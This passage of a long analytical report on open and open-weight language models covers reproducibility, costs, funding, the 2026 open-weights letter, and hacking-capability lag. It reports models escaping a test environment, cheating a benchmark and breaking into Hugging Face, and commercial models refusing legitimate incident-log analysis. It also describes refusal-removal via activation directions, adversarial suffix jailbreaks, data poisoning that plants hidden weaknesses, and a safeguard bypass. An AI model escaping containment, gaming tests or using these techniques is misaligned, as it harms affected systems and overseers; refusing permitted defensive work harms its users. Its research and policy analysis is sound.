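The two models are about equally good, so Open-R1 recovered a working recipe for the small models, and its dataset is public. However, the samples came from R1, so the result does not explain how R1 itself learned to reason. Lin and colleagues call a model fully open only if everything it derives from is public. The Open-R1 model does not qualify because it depends on R1 and Qwen, whose training data is not public.

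Hugging Face does not seem to have completed the other two goals. Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning on smaller models, and their work confirmed DeepSeek's central claim but showed that its paper had left out important details. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored 30 on AIME 2024, compared with the 47 that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. After making four changes to the method, the team scored 50 and published its code and data as DAPO.

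In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, making R1 the first leading language model to be peer-reviewed at a major journal. Eight experts reviewed it, including Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had worked on Open-R1. In response to reviewers, DeepSeek added technical details and said it had not deliberately trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, although V3's web data might contain some. DeepSeek also disclosed R1's additional training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3.

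*Nature*'s review improved the public record, but DeepSeek still kept the complete datasets and training code private. The reviewers judged whether the evidence supported the claims, and reviewers do not normally repeat experiments. Hugging Face, through Open-R1, and the DAPO team found out how much of the work others could repeat.

### The gap to the best models

Fully open models are weaker than the best open-weight ones. Feuer estimates that Snowball, with 67 billion parameters, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. It performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Snowball's average rank on Marin's tests was better, at 8.13 to GPT-OSS's 8.93, but by Marin's statistics the difference would have to exceed 4.14 to be significant. Ai2, which has reason to present OLMo 3 favourably, claims only that the model has narrowed the gap to Qwen 3 at 32 billion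 parameters, and that it used about a sixth as many training tokens.

Compute explains only part of this. By the usual estimate of training compute, the larger Apertus 1.0 model took about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and Marin 535B about 2.5 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly half as much as Apertus, yet it is clearly the stronger model on general tests. Apertus was designed to cover many more languages and to use only data whose owners had not opted out. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, told CSCS that it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

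Post-training may be the bigger obstacle. Feuer says there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning and the open software for it is immature, while other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams.

### Who pays

Nearly all these projects rely on donors or governments. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), chips for Marin 535B came through a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Google had lent the computers for Marin's first models. Both companies sell this kind of hardware, so they benefit when more people learn to train models on it. Their help could end if their interests changed, though it doesn't make the resulting research wrong.

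Support for open models can quickly become uncertain, as it did at Ai2. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, and its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi then joined Microsoft, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led OLMo. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites unnamed people who said that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation, would stop giving it a general annual budget and favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its strategy.

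Ai2 has other support, including its share in a five-year, $152 million project that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia fund to build open models for science. It has also kept working on OLMo, and in October 2026 it published software for training models with up to trillions of parameters. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, links this software to the next generation of OLMo. But some newer funding is for applications, such as a grant to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

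### Copyright in released data

A developer that publishes its training data also shows copyright owners what it used. The Pile contained Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The site that hosted Books3 removed it in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. That autumn, a group of authors sued EleutherAI and several companies.

Open developers have responded by choosing their data more carefully. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were then about two years old. Developers can therefore train a decent small model on such text, but nobody has shown that there is enough of it to train a leading one.

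Apertus uses a wider range of web pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked which sites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from the training data, even pages that others had copied years earlier. They also left some tokens out of the training objective and found that this prevented word-for-word recall of long passages, even ones the model had seen 128 times. Still, a website owner who has not blocked a crawler has not necessarily agreed to let others copy and redistribute the site.

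*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin combined 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens for a recent large training run. Most of the text came from a handful of laboratories. If a court ordered one of them to withdraw a major dataset, several supposedly independent projects would lose part of their training data. An open licence offers limited protection, because the people who compile a dataset often do not own the pages in it.

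### Whether results carry over to larger models

Findings from Pythia or OLMo matter more if they also hold for models like Claude Fable 5.2, which outsiders cannot study in this way. There is good evidence that some quantities change predictably with model size. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's formulas can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. Two of Marin's later runs finished within 1% of the loss the project had publicly forecast, which is more convincing than a formula fitted afterwards. Ai2 used the four smaller Olmicro models to predict the average test score of the largest and was off by less than 0.3 points.

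Some findings about model behaviour also hold across a wide range of sizes. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published data-poisoning experiments in which about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This held even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

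However, averages can hide changes in particular abilities. In one of the original Pythia studies, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became better at questions whose terms were common in the training data, but only after about 65,000 steps. The smaller models showed little sign of this, so a study of them alone would have missed the effect. The low recall in the memorisation study also suggests that small models can be a poor guide to larger ones, since most of what the largest model had memorised was missing from the smallest one's list.

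Training methods do not always transfer either. When Marin used its recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model to train a 32-billion-parameter one, the loss spiked much more often than in the smaller run or in trials at 70 billion. The team had to change the architecture partway through training. Hall's account suggests that Marin has since become much better at avoiding such surprises, but before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial still considered unknown problems the biggest risk. For instance, the team found that leaving out one small term of the training objective did serious damage only when a model was trained on far more data than usual for its size.

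How far a result from a small model applies to a large one depends on what it measures. Loss can be extrapolated fairly safely, but the absence of an ability or a risk in a small model is weak evidence that a large one lacks it. Researchers can strengthen a finding by showing that it holds at several model sizes, which Pythia and Olmicro were built to allow. But these are base models with little or no post-training, and much of a leading model's behaviour now comes from long reinforcement learning on private data. Marin 535B will let outsiders test their findings on a far larger fully open model, although its 23 billion active parameters are less than a quarter of Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

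## The case for open release

Most people who argue for open release want companies to be free to publish weights. Ai2 and Marin already release much more than that. The main current statement of the case is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which asks the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It argues that open weights widen access and lower costs, strengthen competition, give users control over the technology they rely on, and let outsiders find and fix flaws. The evidence is much better for some of these arguments than for others.

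### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

Microsoft organised the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*. It came out four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). The letter doesn't mention China. Nvidia's copy lists the first 25 signatories, and Microsoft's copy had more than 270 by 3 August.

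| Main business | Among the first 25 | Among those who joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Lenovo |
| Cloud services and model hosting | Microsoft, Hugging Face | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI |
| Models | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection | Google, OpenAI, Cohere |
| Business software and security | IBM, Box, ServiceNow, CrowdStrike, Palantir | SAP, Snowflake, Palo Alto Networks |
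| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital | General Catalyst, ARK Invest |
| Non-profit work | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, Open Athena |

Tom's Hardware said that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. However, Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models through its Azure cloud. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier laboratory that had declined.

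Most signatories gain from open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, hosting companies get a product that someone else paid to develop, and software companies get cheaper models to build on. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Google and OpenAI are partial exceptions because they mostly sell closed models, but signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how many businesses benefit from open weights than of whether the arguments are right.

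The letter also defends distillation, which Willison found surprising. The signatories ask policymakers to use targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models, without restricting distillation in general. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said officials found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after the letter. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and agreed that they expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". These concessions carry some weight, because Anthropic would probably earn more with fewer open rivals. Amodei disagreed mainly with the claims about safety.

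### Wider access and lower cost

Once a developer has paid for training and published the weights, everyone else pays only for computing. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can then build on an advanced model without training one. This helps them only if the model is good enough for the job and they can run it or rent it from someone who can.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured prices on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. They weighted each model's price by how much people used it:

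average price = (p₁t₁ + … + pₙtₙ) ÷ (t₁ + … + tₙ),

where *p* is a model's price per million tokens and *t* is the number of tokens it processed. In summer 2025, closed models averaged $1.86 and open ones $0.23. The open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science questions. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, one of the letter's signatories.

Part of this price gap may reflect different kinds of work. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, suggests that people choose closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a fairer comparison because it compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12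 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the closed model in each pair was four or five months older, and a newer closed model might have done the same work for less.

Cost also affects who can do research. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cites a group that spent an average of $2,988 evaluating one database system in one scenario. API providers charge by the token. Researchers who instead run a small open-weight model on a machine rented by the hour can reduce their costs by making their software faster.

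Nagle and Yue also estimated how much money customers could save by switching. They looked for closed models in use that had a cheaper open alternative with a better test score, and moved all of that use to the open model. This would have cut spending on OpenRouter by a median of 70.6%. Applied to their estimate of the whole market for 2025, the saving is

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion.

This figure may not hold for the whole market, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of it and its customers may not be typical. The calculation also leaves out every reason for choosing a model except price and test score. A company may sensibly pay more for reliability, for a supplier it can sue, or to avoid rewriting software tuned to one model. Open models already saved their users a far smaller amount, between $350 million and $1.23 billion across the market.

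People have since become more willing to use open models, at least on OpenRouter. Open models averaged about 21% of tokens there in Nagle and Yue's study. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put their share at 69.1% in mid-2026, counting only models that OpenRouter's data named. OpenRouter customers can switch models easily, so the rest of the market has probably changed less. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in early 2026 that open models produced a quarter of all tokens.

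Critics object that only companies with data centres can run the biggest open models. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, lists a smaller set-up of two servers with Nvidia H200 chips, usually 16 in total. Very few schools or hospitals would buy even the smaller set-up.

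They can rent access instead, but Kimi K3 is not especially cheap. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* lists $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 in November 2025.

The objection is much weaker for smaller models. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes a model that runs on a good laptop. By Alibaba's own figures, it improves on Qwen 3.7-Plus, a closed model that was among the company's strongest three months earlier. The access argument is therefore strongest for work that a small or medium-sized model can do, which the signatories suggest covers most everyday tasks.

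Open models also work much better in some languages than in others. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in 30 languages and found that the open-weight ones did better in languages with more text on the web (a correlation of 0.78). The two commercial models did about equally well regardless of how much web text a language had. A free model may therefore be a poor substitute for a paid one for people whose language has little text on the web.

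### Competition and concentrated power

A closed model's developer controls who sells it. Nagle and Yue found that Claude Sonnet 4 was available from five sources, including Amazon's and Google's clouds, all at the same price. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3 and competed on price and speed. The signatories argue that such competition lowers prices and stops a few companies from keeping most of the gains from AI.

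The evidence on prices is good, but it doesn't prove that competition between hosts is the main reason open models are cheaper. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in log prices. Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training open models, which would make these models cheaper than closed ones even with little competition.

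*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that listed prices varied less between hosts than speed, error handling and the length of text a service accepted. A customer who chooses a host on price alone may get a worse service under the same model name.

There is less evidence that open weights spread economic power. In one week of September 2025, closed models from the ten largest developers on OpenRouter brought in $4.2 million, compared with $142,000 for open ones. Anthropic alone earned $2.7 million. Revenue understates the importance of open models, because they are cheap and earn nothing when people run them on their own computers, but the closed companies were still collecting nearly all the money.

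Even if open models take much of that money away, it may go to other large companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers the release of Kimi K3, finds that the competitive pressure falls mainly on models and much less on the services around them. Customers still need chips and data centres, and few big companies supply either. Several of those suppliers signed the letter. Cheaper models could therefore move profits from OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia and the cloud companies without spreading them widely.

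The supply of open models is also concentrated. Every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data came from a company, and the most powerful open ones of 2025 came mostly from four Chinese firms: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* shows that research has come to depend on such firms, with Chinese models driving the recent growth in scientists' use of open weights while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. These companies can't take back what they have released, but they can keep their next models closed, as Alibaba already does with some of its stronger ones.

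It is also unclear who will keep paying for open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi argues that if Chinese developers rely on distillation, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, competition that badly hurt the closed companies could also weaken the open ones. Artzi suspects that Chinese state subsidies play a part too, but admits that outsiders can't measure this. Even Interconnects, a newsletter that signed the letter, expects the best closed laboratories to remain the most efficient at any level of ability, because they can design their models, tools and hardware to work together.

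Some supporters care more about political power than about prices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the distribution of power and fewer single points of failure among the benefits of open weights. The programmer antirez replied to Amodei that the real danger is a few chief executives making hard choices for humanity without the background or legitimacy to do so. Open weights help with part of this problem by letting other people decide how to use and alter a model, but a few companies still decide which large models to train and when to release them.

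### Control and continuity

A company that uses a model through an API can lose access to it because of a decision by the developer or a government. This happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time. Anthropic also asked Amazon to revoke access for customers who had bought it through Amazon's cloud, for "all users in all regions", according to The Express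 Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so most of what the public knows about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws, and that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

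The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that such concerns also affected OpenAI, which was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

A customer with a downloaded model could have kept using it throughout. The episode is strong evidence that customers can suddenly lose access through no fault of their own, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does. The two models had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so most customers could go back to what they had been using the week before. Losing a model that a company had built its products around for a year would do much more harm.

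Control over a model also lets users do work that a provider's filters block. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. The company's business depends on open models, but it added that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial ones. A single case can't establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

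These benefits go mainly to people who run the model themselves, and most users of the largest models don't. If a host withdraws an open model or changes how it runs, its customers can move to another host, whereas users of a closed model have nowhere else to get it. LLM Gateway, which sells access to models, says the practical benefit of Kimi K3 for most teams is bargaining power rather than the ability to run it themselves.

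Open weights remove the developer's ability to switch a model off, which is valuable, but they do not protect users from a legal ban. If the United States prohibited its companies from using Chinese models, an American firm with a copy of Kimi K3 on its own servers could no longer lawfully use it.

### Whether outside scrutiny makes models safer

The fourth argument is that outsiders who have the weights can find problems that an API would hide, and that developers can then fix them. There is little doubt about the first part. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in an article that certain types of safety research require weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. It has no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since the same article warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a permanent risk of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*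 (2026) likewise says that some interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the model's parameters.

A good example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models. They recorded the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers at each step, while giving them harmful and harmless requests. They then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

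r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

When researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity that lay along a direction *r*, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding *r* made them refuse harmless ones too. These experiments required access to the models' internals, which an ordinary API does not provide. The study showed that refusal training was surprisingly shallow, which is useful for anyone trying to improve it. It also gave people a cheap way to remove refusals from models they had already downloaded.

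Research on open models can reveal weaknesses in closed ones and provide safety techniques for them. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking text that would make a model obey harmful requests. Their search used gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output and can be calculated only with the model's weights. Many of the strings that worked on the open-weight model Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques that others developed on open ones.

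It is harder to show that these discoveries make the open models themselves safer. OpenAI can respond to a new attack by changing its filters for every user at once, but Meta can't do that for copies of Llama on other people's computers. Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, though he wants tests to decide the question. Giving selected researchers access to companies' weights might also provide some of the benefits without a public release.

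The signatories also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders don't see. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. According to Axios, the OpenAI models responsible had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a laboratory, and thinks leaks of untested models are more dangerous than releases of tested ones. These are good reasons for outsiders to supervise laboratories more closely, but weaker reasons for releasing weights, because the accident at OpenAI happened during testing and involved a model the company had not yet released.

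### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The letter begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote much of the software that runs the internet. The signatories say that open-source software proved transparency can be more secure than secrecy, and they expect the same of AI.

In open-source software, a programmer who finds a flaw can point to the line of code responsible and propose a fix. The maintainers check the fix and publish a new version, which many computers install automatically, so one person's discovery can protect millions of users within days.

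A model usually has no such line. A bad answer may depend on millions of weights, none of which means much alone. Weights may be becoming easier to interpret, however. Willison describes a November 2026 study by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which found that leading models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, could interpret and edit a model's raw weights presented as text. Willison got Qwen 3.8 27B to interpret one of the study's examples on his laptop. Reading a large model this way is still a long way off. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion weights but can read only about a million tokens at once.

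Correcting a model is also less precise than correcting a program. Developers normally have to train the model further, which can change behaviour they didn't intend to change. They can publish the improved weights, but they can't replace the copies people already have. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace.

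Old copies of programs survive, as old copies of models do, so the more important difference is who they harm. An outdated web browser mainly endangers its user, who has a good reason to update. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has a good reason to keep the version with the weakest safeguards, and other people bear the harm. The comparison with software works much better for ordinary faults, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, because users want the corrected version.

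Open-source projects also usually accept corrections from outsiders. Anyone can publish an altered copy of Kimi K3, but Moonshot decides what goes into the next official version, and outsiders can't inspect the data it uses. Marin, which publishes its data and lets anyone propose an experiment, is much closer to the software projects the signatories praise.

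## The case against open release

Few critics of open release object to it for every model. Even Amodei, in the statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. The dispute is about the most capable models. Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and her colleagues set out the case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They expected that some models of the near future would be too dangerous for their developers to publish, at least at first. The argument has five premises:

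1. Some models can help people cause serious harm that they could not easily cause otherwise.
2. People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. The developer cannot take a release back.
4. Attackers gain more from the model than defenders do.
5. Keeping the weights private would prevent much of the harm.

If any of these is false for a particular model, the case for withholding it is much weaker. Seger and colleagues wrote when Llama 2 was one of the best models anyone could download, so they were mostly forecasting. They also worried about ordinary flaws, because people who build on an open model inherit its flaws and may never install a corrected version.

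Amodei's statement is narrower than many of his critics assumed. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. Open weights matter to his second fear, that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He still opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position is more credible because a ban would have helped Anthropic more. But he also wants tougher action against distillation, which would hurt several of Anthropic's open-weight rivals.

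### Harm beyond what people can already do

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if library books explain it too. What matters is marginal risk, the extra harm a release causes beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024):

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
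2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of how much open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. They already write convincing emails, and mail filters and web browsers block many attacks however well they are worded. A study that shows only that a model can write such emails cheaply will sound alarming, but an assessment has to show that better wording gets more attacks through.

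Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most of it skipped some of these steps. Studies of biological weapons, for example, had shown that models gave out dangerous information but had not checked whether a search engine did the same. The team also applied the steps to two threats. It judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use models too. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce and which victims could do little about.

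The US government used the same idea that year. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting such models but did not rule out a future need for restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

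Both conclusions are about models from 2024 or earlier. The six steps are still useful, but applying the fourth step to hacking now leads to a different result.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a standard, because the baseline rises with every release. If each of ten open models is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, each would pass the test, yet together they might add a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models people could download two years earlier.

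### How far open models trail closed ones

The existing risk depends partly on what closed models can do, and the closed ones usually get there first. The capability lag for a given level of ability is

lag = date an open-weight model reaches the level − date a closed model reached it.

While an ability is available only through a closed model, people with access to that model can prepare for the day when anyone can have the same ability without the safeguards.

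In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. Some tasks were within reach of a technically minded beginner, while others needed ten years' experience. AISI then matched each open model with the closed model that had the most similar results and compared their release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

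AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

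AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few networks to test on. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The fall from 2025 is suggestive, but each figure depends on a handful of models, so one strong or weak release could move it by months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, independently reached similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability.

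The research group Epoch AI combines tests of many kinds of abilities into one index. On this index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, or eight points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so the narrowing that AISI found in hacking does not seem to reflect a general trend.

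| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated attacks | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking overall | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | best available since January 2026 | general ability | 4 months on average |

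Public tests may understate the gap between open and proprietary models. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found the gap almost twice as large on the private tests. The private figure may be too high, however, because some testers used hosting companies that may have run the open models badly. CAISI saw a similar pattern in programming. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 above Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on standard coding tests, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test.

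A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. On graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%.

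### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

In July 2026, open models were still well short of the level reached in that April jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the largest open-weight model of that month. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is an attack that lets a hacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20. In "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

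In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 took over an entire test network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built through it.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after that assessment. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws and reported a score of 84.5% on a test of this, above Anthropic's Fable 5. The result worried Z.ai enough that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, whose main products are closed models,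 responded by publicly warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best.

Independent tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for hacking, but they differ on how strong it was. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models on 17 September. They found that its safeguards were weak and that it could build complete attacks without human help. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, nearly five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

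Barry found a wider gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from its August launch gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular ran 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, though behind the leading closed models.

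These findings can all be true. A model may be able to do something that only Mythos Preview could do in April but do it less often, which would lower its average score. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a cheaper rival, so its comparison with Mythos Preview deserves more caution than CAISI's ranking. Even on the lower estimates, the first premise now holds for hacking, because an open-weight model can do much of the attack work that used to need a skilled person.

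For a criminal, the lag may be shorter than any of these figures. CAISI measured the American models' maximum hacking ability, with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get versions that block many hacking requests. A criminal who cannot get past those blocks might already find an open model more useful than a stronger closed one.

### How a shorter lag changes the answer

A small example with invented numbers shows why a few months matter. Suppose that a closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with access to it fix 100 a month. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out some months later. Each month, attackers exploit 1% of the remaining flaws without the open model, or 5% with it. Suppose also that the open release prevents 20 other attacks by helping small organisations that had no access to the closed model.

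Defenders fix the flaws at a steady rate, so on average half of those remaining at the time of release are open during the period it takes to fix them all:

attacks = monthly rate × (flaws at release ÷ 2) × months needed to fix them.

| | Lag of nine months | Lag of four months |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws left at release | 100 | 600 |
| Months needed to fix them | 1 | 6 |
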